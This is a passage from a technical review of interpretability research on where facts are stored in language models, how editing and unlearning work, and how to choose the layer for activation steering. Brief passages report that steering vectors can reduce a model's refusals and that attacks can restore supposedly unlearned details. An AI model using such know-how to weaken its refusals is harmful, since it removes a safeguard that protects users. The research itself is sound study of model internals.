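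The two groups disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Meng, Bau and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues as showing that layers can be reordered with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage. The distance of the swap may explain some of the disagreement, since Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to layer order makes their explanation surprising, and they leave it as a hypothesis.

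A researcher also has to decide what an edit should preserve. For example, changing an island's location can make the model describe the island as a university campus, a problem called essence drift. Hase and colleagues estimated this drift by measuring how much an edit lowered the probability the model assigned to descriptions of the subject it had generated before the edit. By this measure, later layers were generally better to edit, mostly the opposite of what they found with their other measures. Including it in the overall score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best layers slightly towards the middle of the model.

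Researchers can avoid relying on attribution by trying an edit at each candidate layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites Hase and colleagues as a reason for doing so. It tests ROME across the layers of Mamba-2.8b, which isn't a transformer, and the transformer Pythia-2.8b, using 2,000 CounterFact examples. Testing every layer takes more computation than choosing one from a trace, but it directly measures how well the edit works.

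### Removing knowledge instead of overriding it

In the example above, the edited model answers "Sweden" while layer 17 still supports "Spain". This is acceptable if the aim is to correct a fact in ordinary use, but not if the aim is to unlearn the fact, because a different prompt or a little retraining might bring the old answer back. The rewrite score doesn't measure whether the old answer can return, so localisation could matter for unlearning even if it hardly affects whether a model gives a new answer.

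Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this possibility on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They distinguish two ways of locating a fact. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing and attribution patching, scores a component by its effect on the final answer. Fact-lookup localisation looks for the MLP blocks that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject, before other components extract the fact as an answer.

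For facts about which sport an athlete plays, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from the residual stream after each layer, and selected the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so for that dataset they used patching, first to find the components that directly changed the answer's logit, and then to find the MLP blocks that affected the logit through those components.

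Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected components to give new answers, while training them to preserve the model's other facts and its handling of ordinary text. The selections from output tracing, fact lookup and random choice contained equal numbers of parameters. They also compared these selections with training the whole model, all the MLP blocks, or a random selection of MLP blocks. The MLP comparisons matter because fact lookup selects only MLP blocks, which might be better to edit whatever their layer.

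Their tests looked for knowledge that the edit had left behind:

- Multiple-choice questions checked whether the old answer returned in a different format.
- Retraining on half of the edited facts checked whether the other half came back.
- Probes checked whether the internal states still held the old answer.

Guo and colleagues report that fact-lookup edits were more robust than the alternatives and had fewer side effects. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. Their explanation is that output tracing tends to select the components that extract and format an answer. Changing those components can block one route to the fact but leave the fact in the residual stream, where the model can retrieve it by another route when given a multiple-choice question.

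Guo and colleagues' result agrees with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but challenges the broader conclusion that localisation doesn't help with editing. However, Guo and colleagues chose layers for a dataset or a group of facts, so their result is better evidence that localisation can find a useful region than that it can find the layer for a single fact. The probe method also shows that causal evidence isn't always more useful for choosing where to edit. Probe accuracy only measures an association, yet it located better places to edit than causal methods did, perhaps because a sudden rise in accuracy between layers shows where the model adds the information.

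*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites a contrary result from Lee and colleagues (2025). According to *LACUNA*, both that study and the one by Hase and colleagues showed that success does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. The disagreement with Guo and colleagues could reflect how the knowledge was located or how its removal was tested. Older evidence may not resolve it, since *SIMU* (2025) notes that most of the localised methods it reviews were tried on models such as BERT, and that their transfer to models that generate text has been little studied.

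All of these studies are limited because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Checking one attribution method against another would only show whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They continued training language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group's members could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update any weight.

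Boglioni and colleagues then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and remember the other three. Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers applied a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it erased the details and resisted those attacks much better.

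This is good evidence that accurate localisation can help, and it suggests that poor localisation explains some of the earlier failures. But the experiment's design makes accuracy unusually useful. It keeps the details to forget and the details to retain in separate weights, so a precise edit can hardly damage the wrong ones. In an ordinary model, those weights may overlap. Boglioni and colleagues cite research by Chang and colleagues in which attribution selected largely the same neurons for different memorised passages.

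The successful method changed a small random set of individual weights drawn from every layer except the last two, so the result does not support editing a single layer either.

### Attributing a behaviour to the weights themselves

Causal tracing scores activations, and the editor then changes weights. Arora, Acharya and colleagues removed this mismatch by applying Matryoshka Attribution to weights directly. They started with two versions of a model, one from before it was trained to follow instructions and one from after. Instead of mixing clean and corrupted activations, the mask now mixes the two versions of each weight:

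weight used = original value + α × (value after training − original value)

At α = 1 the weight keeps its full change from training, and at α = 0 it returns to its original value. Each α applies to a small group of weights, such as one of a single MLP neuron's vectors. The method can also target behaviour that shows only in whole responses. The partly restored model writes several responses to a prompt, a separate model rates them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the α values to make highly rated responses more likely.

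In one experiment, Arora, Acharya and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for a single behaviour that the training had introduced. They largely removed the behaviour by returning 2% of the weights to their original values in a model with 1 billion parameters, and 1% in a model with 8 billion. Other abilities mostly survived. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell from 29.5% to 28.5% in the smaller model and from 81.0% to 79.5% in the larger one, both well within the margin of error.

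They also selected the same share of weights with expected gradients. This weakened the behaviour too, but GSM8K accuracy in the smaller model fell to 10.5%. In the larger model, the instruction-following score fell from 74.7% to 47.5%, whereas with Matryoshka Attribution it fell only to 71.7%. Both methods found weights that affected the behaviour, but editing those chosen by expected gradients did much more damage to the models' other abilities.

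This experiment connects attribution to intervention more closely than causal tracing does, because training the scores uses the same operation as the final edit. It requires a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared. Such a version often exists for behaviours added by fine-tuning, but a model learns most of its facts during pretraining alongside everything else, so no available checkpoint lacks just one of them.

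A selection of 1% of the weights can still be spread across every layer, as a small set of attention heads can. A researcher can restore only those weights, whereas restoring a whole layer would also undo the training's other changes to that layer.

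## What adding a vector at one layer does, and how the layer is chosen

In activation steering, a researcher takes the residual state h after a chosen layer at one token position and replaces it with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The steering vector v sets the direction of the push, and the coefficient α sets its strength and sign.

Researchers usually compute v as a difference of means. They collect pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour, such as a question followed by a flattering answer and the same question followed by an honest one. They record the state after layer l for each text (h⁺ with the behaviour, h⁻ without it) and average the differences:

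v(l) = average of [h⁺(l) − h⁻(l)]

If two pairs give differences of (3, 2) and (3, −2), the average is (3, 0), which keeps what the pairs share and cancels what is specific to one example. This method is called contrastive activation addition (CAA). *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used it with between 204 and 900 pairs for each behaviour.

### How far a single-layer intervention reaches

Suppose a researcher adds αv after layer 12 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 31. The final state is then

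x(L) = state after layer 12 + αv + recomputed writes of layers 13 to 31

The skip connections keep the vector in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Every layer from 13 onwards receives it as part of its input and may change its output as a result. "Steering at layer 12" refers only to where the vector enters. The vector is added after layer 12 has produced its output, so that layer's input changes only once the model has generated different text.

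*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained to improve reasoning raised performance by similar amounts at different layers. The vectors seem to do this by different mechanisms. If an early vector worked by turning into the vector that one would have added later, the change it caused in later layers should resemble those layers' own steering vectors, but it soon became almost orthogonal to them. Equal success at two layers therefore doesn't mean that both vectors act on the same thing.

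### Attribution and sensitivity

For a small α, calculus gives the effect of steering on the logit difference. If g is the gradient ∂LD/∂h at the chosen state, then

LD(h + αv) ≈ LD(h) + α(v · g)

If the researcher adds the vector at several token positions, the effects at those positions add up. Gradient-based attribution multiplies the same gradient by the difference between the clean and the corrupted state, while steering multiplies it by whatever the researcher adds. The two can rank layers differently even in the three-layer toy network used earlier to compare attribution methods:

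| Place | Residual state | Attribution of the state | Change in output from adding 1 | Change from adding a tenth of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| After layer 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After layer 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

All three states have the same attribution, but adding 1 after layer 2 has only half the effect, because layer 3 halves its input. The state after layer 2 is twice as large and the output is half as sensitive to it, so the attribution, which is the product of the two, stays the same.

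The score of a layer's write can also mislead, because a layer whose write weakens a behaviour can still be a good place to add a vector that strengthens it. Layer 3's write has a score of −2 because it lowers the output, but adding 1 just after layer 3 raises the output as much as adding 1 after layer 1.

The last column depends on the network having only one dimension, where adding a tenth of the state always produces a tenth of its attribution. In a real model, v usually points in a different direction from the state, so pushes of equal relative size can have very different effects. The column still shows that the ranking of layers depends on how we define an equal push.

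### What happens at larger doses

The approximation describes small changes to the logit difference. A token's probability can rise and then fall even when every logit changes linearly with α. Suppose there are only three possible next tokens. An ordinary word has a logit of 4 that steering doesn't affect, "happy" starts at 2 and gains 1 per unit of α, and an exclamation mark starts at −4 and gains 2 per unit. The probability of "happy" rises from 12% at α = 0 to 79% at α = 4, then falls back to 12% at α = 8, where the exclamation mark is the most likely token.

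*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts bumps of this kind and reports finding them in real models. The predictions fitted worst for steering at early layers, where the tokens that dominated at large α were less often related to the intended concept.

Layer normalisation also limits the effect of the added vector. Suppose the state is (0, 10), we add αv with v = (1, 0), and the next block receives the result scaled to length 1. The block receives about (0.20, 0.98) at α = 2, (0.71, 0.71) at α = 10, and (0.98, 0.20) at α = 50. The linear approximation gives 0.2, 1 and 5 for the first number. As α grows, the first number levels off near 1, while the second, which stands for everything else in the state, shrinks toward 0. This is one way strong steering can damage abilities unrelated to the behaviour.

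Extreme values of α severely degrade the output. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses this to set the range of its experiments, extending α in both directions until one or two settings produce incoherent text or broken images.

### Measuring the dose against the residual stream

Each block normalises the residual state before reading it, so how much an added vector changes the block's input depends on the vector's length relative to the state's. A vector of length 10 is 20% of the length of a state of length 50, but only 5% of one of length 200. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that the length of the residual state in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose quickly in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and rose steeply near the output. If a researcher tests a vector of fixed length at every layer of such a model, the vector is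 smallest relative to the state in the late layers, which may look unresponsive for that reason alone.

Difference-of-means vectors have their own lengths, which also vary by layer, so using the same α everywhere doesn't solve the problem. Raj reports the relative dose instead:

η = length of αv / average length of the residual state at that layer

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) make the same correction in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. Because α means something different in each intervention method they compare, they measure how far an intervention moves the state relative to the state's size.

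The strength of an added vector can differ between a paper's description and its code. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, scales each vector by the layer's median residual length so that the strength setting α "means the same thing at every depth". But the published code also multiplies the vector by a factor that falls from 1 at layer 0 to 0 at layer 31. At α = 0.3, the added vector's length is therefore 30% of the median at layer 0 but about 15% at layer 15.

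The relative dose also applies only at the layer where the vector is added. A vector of length 10 added to a stream of length 50 starts at 20% of the stream's length, but falls to about 5% by the time the stream has grown to 200, assuming that no layer amplifies or opposes the vector. Adding the vector earlier lets it influence more layers but doesn't increase its share of the final state.

Some models, such as the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), rescale the residual stream after each block to keep its length roughly constant. A vector of a given length would then be about equally large relative to the stream at any depth, although the rescaling would also shrink a vector added early as it passes through later blocks.

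### Sweeps and the middle-layer habit

The most direct way to choose a layer is to steer at each one and measure the result on prompts not used to build the vector. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) did this for two chat models and found that the best layer hardly changed between datasets. It used layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) found the strongest effects at about layers 8 to 13 and weaker ones on either side.

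Results like these encourage researchers to skip the sweep and steer somewhere in the middle third of the model, a habit noted in *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026). Raj's sweep, which covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models, gives a good idea of how well this habit works. Raj tried every layer at α = −1 and α = 1, then tested the nine layers around the best one at nine strengths from −2 to 2. Raj chose the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.

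| Model | Number of layers | Layers selected | Position (0 = first layer, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Within each model, the layers selected for all seven behaviours fell in a region of three to five layers, but the position of that region differed between models. The middle third of the network contains most of the selected layers only because it is about ten layers wide. A researcher who chose the midpoint would miss the region in both Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

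These regions may partly reflect differences in intervention strength. Raj compared layers over the same range of α, which corresponds to different values of η at different depths, so a layer could appear most effective because the intervention there was stronger.

The narrow regions may also be specific to vectors made from averages. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used gradient descent to find vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence, and these worked almost perfectly at any layer except the first and last. Training through the later layers can fit a vector to the layer where it is added, as it does for ROME's value vector, whereas a difference of means is computed without this optimisation.

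### Scoring layers without steering

A sweep needs many runs, so several methods try to pick the layer from the activations already collected to build the vector. Dang and Ngo compute the difference of means at every layer and keep the direction that is most similar, on average, to those of the other layers. They then project the average activation of each class of prompts at each layer onto that direction, and steer only at layers where the two projections have opposite signs.

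Dang and Ngo steer only at selected layers because, they argue, the model represents the feature clearly there, and steering elsewhere disrupts the model for little gain. Across eight models, their method never exceeded the perplexity threshold they had set, whereas earlier rotation methods often did. But they also replaced the earlier methods' rotation with one that preserves the length of the state, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from choosing layers.

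The sign rule can exclude a layer where the classes are well separated, because a large component shared by both classes can give their projections the same sign. A layer with projections of 6 and 2 fails the rule, although the classes are 4 apart, while a layer with projections of 0.5 and −0.5 passes with a gap of only 1.

TopoSteer, developed by Nguyen and colleagues, scores each layer by how much the difference in activations between the two texts of a pair varies from pair to pair. It rescales the activations at each layer to a common spread and plots each pair's difference as a point. The score is the total length of the shortest tree of straight lines connecting the points, and the method steers at the layers with the highest scores.

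For example, the points (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3) have a tree of length 3, and so do (9, 0), (9, 1) and (9, 3), although the average of the second set is a much longer vector. Apart from the effect of rescaling, the score does not depend on the average that the researcher is going to add. An average probably represents the pairs better when they agree, so a rule that favours disagreement needs strong experimental support.

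Nguyen and colleagues tested it on six tasks in which a model answers questions in line with a given personality. They compared it with random choice and with LayerNavigator, a 2025 method that favours layers where the classes are easy to separate and the pairs point the same way. They also tried a variant of TopoSteer that sets the length of every difference to 1 before scoring. With one steered layer, the average probability of the intended answer was:

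| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

In the two largest Qwen models, steering moved the answers by less than one percentage point whichever method was used to choose the layer, so these results provide little evidence about which choices are better.

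Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, covering five models and one, two or three steered layers. That count is for TopoSteer's unit-length variant, while the standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one. This weakens their explanation, because they criticise LayerNavigator for using only the directions of the differences and ignoring their lengths, and the more successful variant does the same.

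The choice of layer can still matter a lot. On one task in Qwen-3B, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23, and the model gave the intended answer 51.6% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. The unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35, far from the middle of the model, and reached 84.9%.

When Nguyen and colleagues steered several layers, they also tried adding the vectors one at a time and recomputing the activations after each addition. This accounts for an early vector's effect on later layers, but it didn't consistently improve the results.

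### Choosing a different layer for each prompt

All these methods fix the layer in advance for a whole behaviour. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue that the best layer depends on the prompt. They steer each prompt at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, record the difference in log-probability between the desired and the undesired answer at each strength, and fit a straight line. The slope is the prompt's steerability, and a negative slope means that steering pushes the model towards the undesired answer.

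On 13 datasets, using the best layer for each prompt instead of one fixed layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer was on average 3.8 and 6.5 layers away from the fixed one, respectively. These gains are upper limits, because finding the best layer requires testing every layer on the same prompt. They also cannot be negative, because the fixed layer is one of the candidates.

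Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the layer. They swept all layers for each training prompt, labelled the prompt with its best layer, and taught the network to predict that label from a numerical summary of the text. They then tested it on new prompts, both with CAA and with Learn to Steer (L2S), which predicts a separate vector for each prompt:

| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer |
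|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, CAA | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2, L2S | 2.10 | 2.36 |
| Qwen 1.5, CAA | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| Qwen 1.5, L2S | 1.89 | 2.07 |

Predicting the layer raised steerability by 10% to 19%, much less than the upper limits for CAA. With CAA in Llama 2, it also raised the share of prompts steered in the intended direction from 75% to 85%. The improvement held when the researchers added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Changing the vector helped more. Replacing CAA with L2S at a fixed layer raised steerability by 67% in Llama 2 and 26% in Qwen 1.5.

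Steerability has the same weakness as other comparisons at equal α, because a steep slope can come from a long vector as well as from a responsive layer. A layer may therefore rank best for a prompt partly because its vector is longer.

Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a related method that learns from trial runs and can choose several layers for each prompt. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% on their personality tasks, compared with 78.9% for standard TopoSteer, and took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4. By their figures, TopoSteer's unit-length variant would average about 81.5%, but only because of its large lead in Qwen-3B. W2S-Multi did better in the other four models, so steering the model and measuring the result seems worth a few extra minutes.

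### The layer a vector comes from

A steering vector has a source layer, where the researcher recorded the activations, and an intervention layer, where the researcher adds the vector. These are often the same layer, as in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, but they can differ. In the toy network, the clean and corrupted states differ most after layer 2, where the difference is 4. Layer 2 still isn't the best layer to steer, because adding 4 there changes the output by 2, whereas adding 4 after layer 1 or layer 3 changes the output by 4.

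In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) searched over four source layers, four intervention layers and the steering strength in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the best combination for each kind of source text, then compared which kind gave the most useful vectors. They counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the behaviour and was still readable.

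Ye and colleagues found that vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour. The difference remained when they chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. They conclude that the useful signal reflects what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written.

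If all the vectors in a layer sweep come from finished answers, a layer may fail because its vector is poor, and the same layer might work well with a vector from a better source.

### Behaviour against capability

Steering at a layer is of little use if it shifts the target behaviour but damages the model's other abilities. After the layer had been chosen by its effect on behaviour, Raj looked for the steering coefficient with the largest effect that kept losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Raj then fixed the settings and repeated the measurements on new questions. There were 56 cases, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions.

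Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and by 12.4 points on new data. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the increase depends on the vector's direction and not just its length.

Capability was less predictable. With a limit of 1 point, no useful coefficient was safe enough in 32 of the 56 cases. In the other 24, steering still shifted the behaviour on new questions in 23 cases but stayed within the limit in only nine. With a limit of 3 points, 55 cases allowed some steering. Steering shifted the behaviour on new questions in 48 of these, stayed within the limit in 44 and did both in 40. With a limit of 5 points, it did both in 43 of the 56 cases.

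Raj concludes that preserving capability is harder than changing behaviour when the limit is tight. The evidence for this is weaker than the count of nine suggests, because an intervention passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval was within the limit. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, with equal numbers becoming right and wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of a 95% interval would typically be about 1.1 points below zero, so the intervention would fail. Raj acknowledges that sampling error may explain some of the failures. When the limit was 3 points, the two requirements were almost equally hard to meet.

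Abilities that the 3-point limit did not cover show clearer evidence of damage. At the settings chosen for that limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and by more where η was larger. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, although each test used only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Raj did not consider capability when choosing the layer, so another layer might have achieved a similar change in behaviour with less damage.

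Steering one behaviour can also change others. Raj steered each behaviour and measured the other six at seven depths, keeping η at 0.20 throughout. The average side effect peaked at 3.6 percentage points at a depth of about 0.42, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 at the other depths. The dose was the same at every depth, so it can't explain the peak. The peak falls within or next to the regions where steering worked best in three of the four models, so the layers that give the most control over one behaviour may also disturb others most. The similarity between two vectors gave some indication of whether the side effect would be positive or negative, but almost none of its size.

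Most of these tests asked the model to choose between two answers. When Raj let the models write freely, sycophancy still rose and fell as intended. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and steering in either direction slightly raised the hallucination score. Some steered responses from Llama 3.1 never ended. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar problem in four smaller or older models, where interventions on internal states often made the text less coherent and did worse than asking for the desired content in the prompt.

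## Whether localisation predicts where steering works

A measurement that predicts where steering will work could save researchers from sweeping every layer. Three studies from 2026 tested such measurements and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that one form of localisation predicts steering well. *Predictive Memory Localization* reports that several other forms add almost nothing to a forecast. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found that models whose answers settle at the same depth can respond very differently to the same intervention.

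### Logit-lens accuracy as a predictor

Billa's predictor is the share of prompts on which the logit lens, applied at a given layer, ranks the correct answer first. The lens ranks the whole vocabulary, about 256,000 tokens in Gemma-2-2B, so random guessing would score almost zero. The measure requires no training, but every answer has to be a single token, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,".

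To steer the model towards one answer, such as "November", Billa took the mean activation on prompts with that answer and subtracted the mean activation on the other prompts. Adding the resulting vector to the activations on the other prompts should make "November" more likely. The steering effect is the rise in its probability.

Researchers can use the predictor to tell which concepts they can steer at all. Billa built 25 families of prompts, each with two possible answers (such as Europe or Asia), similar numbers of prompts for each answer and consistent templates. Up to 24 families gave steering results in each of five models. A family's highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, Europe/Asia reached an accuracy of 41% and a steering effect of 19.8 percentage points, while both figures were zero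 for ancient/modern.

Part of this correlation comes from families like ancient/modern, where lens accuracy is zero and steering has no effect. Among families with lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, with 9 to 14 families per model. In Gemma, plant/animal had the second-highest accuracy (49%), yet steering moved it by only 3.8 points, compared with 14.6 points for solid/liquid, which had an accuracy of 21%.

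The correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant across families that differed in prompt format and number of possible answers. Billa built the controlled families to remove those differences, which is a sound way to isolate the relationship. However, someone choosing between real behaviours will usually find that they differ in these ways.

The length of the steering vector may also explain some of the result. Billa added each vector at its natural length, which ranged from 2.4 for natural/artificial to 149 for arithmetic. For the ten families whose lengths Billa lists, length has a rank correlation of 0.68 with the steering effect, compared with 0.55 for lens accuracy. Ten hand-picked families aren't enough to determine which is the better predictor, but they show that a steering effect may be weak because the vector was short.

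Lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B also predicted steering effects in Qwen2.5-7B (0.85) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.88), almost as well as those models' own lens accuracy did. Much of what the measure captures therefore seems to depend on the concept and its prompts, such as whether models know the answer, rather than on a location inside one model.

### Choosing the layer

The predictor can also be used to pick a layer. For five broader families, Billa compared lens accuracy with the steering effect layer by layer and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. But both rise with depth, and anything else that rises with depth would also correlate with the steering effect. After Billa controlled for layer number in Gemma-2-2B, the pooled correlation was 0.51. Even this may be too high, because the control removes only a linear trend. Lens accuracy is zero for most of the model and then rises steeply, so a steering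 effect with a similar late rise would still correlate with it.

A fixed choice of layer gives a more practical comparison. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The steering effects, in percentage points, were:

| Family | Best layer, found by trying all | Layer with the highest lens accuracy | Layer 24 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Word transformations | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
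| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

Steering at the layer where the lens was most accurate gained at most 1.8 points over always steering at the second-last layer. It also required an exception for the last layer, because the lens's accuracy on geography peaked there but steering there produced only 0.1% of the best effect. The vectors for word transformations and analogies came from only four and three prompts with the target answer, respectively, so their results are weak evidence for any rule.

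The lens does correctly predict that steering fails in the middle of the model for this kind of task. At layer 13, lens accuracy was zero for all five families, and steering had almost no effect. Billa saw the same in generated text. Adding a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 made Gemma complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while adding one at layer 13 left the completion unchanged. For behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, by contrast, Raj found that the best layers were near the middle.

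### Output alignment

Billa explains why steering succeeds at late layers by how the unembedding acts on the steering vector. If we ignore normalisation and any response from later layers, adding the vector changes a token's logit by the vector's direct logit attribution score for that token. Suppose the unembedding vector for "Paris" is (1, 0). Adding (3, 0) raises the logit of "Paris" by 3, while adding (0, 3) leaves it unchanged, although both vectors have the same length. Billa calls a concept output-aligned when applying the model's unembedding to the residual state recovers it.

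In three models, the steering vector's direct score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. In the even/odd family, the vector was not aligned with the target word. Lens accuracy for this family in Gemma-2-2B was 27%, but the vector that separated the two groups ranked the target word below more than 13,000 other tokens, and steering raised the word's probability by less than one percentage point.

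A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the unembedding, offers a test of this explanation. If decoding alone mattered, a lens that decodes better should also be a better guide to where to steer. Answers could be decoded several layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the ordinary lens, but it was a worse guide to where to steer. In four of the five families, steering at the layer selected with the tuned lens gave between −2% and 88% of the best possible effect.

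Billa draws the same lesson from trained probes, which were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer with the best probe accuracy raised the target's probability by 0.4 points, compared with 35.0 points at the layer where steering worked best. However, only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so if the probe's task was to tell these from the rest, answering "no" every time would have scored about 98%.

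Output alignment explains steering best near the end of the model, where few layers remain to process the change. An early change can also work because later layers compute from it, as when Shih and colleagues edited a hidden bit at layer 12. Refusal may be another case. It has no single correct token, so Billa measured how well a direction separated harmful from harmless prompts at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Across eight layers, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. Separability can therefore predict steering for some behaviours, although here too both quantities rose with depth.

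Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct each residual state before applying the lens, in order to find information that the unembedding cannot yet decode. The correction raised accuracy on geography from 28% to 100%. Billa suggests that nonlinear steering methods might work at layers where this network succeeds and the lens alone fails, but did not test any.

### Forecasting from a small test dose

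*Predictive Memory Localization* compares measurements from an unmodified run with the response to a weak intervention. Its 3,000 records come from nine sets of questions. For each record, the researchers built steering vectors from statements of a desired answer and a contrasting one, then added them at layers 7 and 11 of Qwen3-1.7B. They measured the answer margin, the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the contrasting one.

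Each record also had questions on closely related facts and on unrelated abilities, to detect side effects. One chemistry record included a question about how long a nuclear polarisation takes to decay and a related question about the relaxation time used in the calculation.

The researchers first steered along random directions and set the effect threshold for each kind of question at the 95th percentile of the resulting responses. For the target questions, a margin change had to exceed 0.175 in the intended direction to count as an effect. A "clean" effect crosses the target threshold without crossing either threshold for damage.

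They then tried to predict which vectors would cross these thresholds at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, in both directions. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen vector that crossed a threshold gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Suppose two vectors that crossed got forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4, and three that didn't got 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The vector that crossed has the higher forecast in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

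Averaged over eight outcomes on records not used for training, the results were:

| Information used for the forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Margins before steering and basic descriptions of the record, layer and method | 0.686 |
| The same, plus static localisation | 0.688 |
| The same as the first row, plus responses at strength 0.1 | 0.848 |

Static localisation here means how well the two sets of statements separate at the layer, how salient their difference is, and how well different methods agree on its direction. The pattern also held on a subset of 500 records in three models, where using all the information gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83. Static localisation changed this score by −0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, while the small dose added 16.4 to 21.7 points.

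The effect of steering at a small strength can predict the effect at a larger one as long as the response stays roughly linear. If a strength of 0.1 moves the margin by 0.05, linear extrapolation gives a change of 0.25 at a strength of 0.5, which would cross the threshold. The small response reflects the combined effect of the vector and all later layers, including any compensation that already occurs at that strength. However, measuring it tests the intervention directly rather than localising the behaviour.

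The static measures were unlikely to succeed. Each vector came from 6 to 13 statements of each kind, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. With so few points, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets, so separability gives little information about any particular record. The study also used only two layers per model, and the researchers chose layers 7 and 11 because steering moved the margins most there. It therefore tests which vectors will work at a promising layer, but not whether localisation can find that layer. Its measures did not include lens accuracy or patching.

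The effects were modest in the main experiment. At layer 7, the best kind of vector crossed the target threshold in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random vectors, so many of the events in the forecast would have happened with a random vector too. (The random figure is above 5% because a vector could succeed in either direction.) The gap between the best kind of vector and random vectors was much wider in Qwen3.5-2B, at 32.0% against 8.6%.

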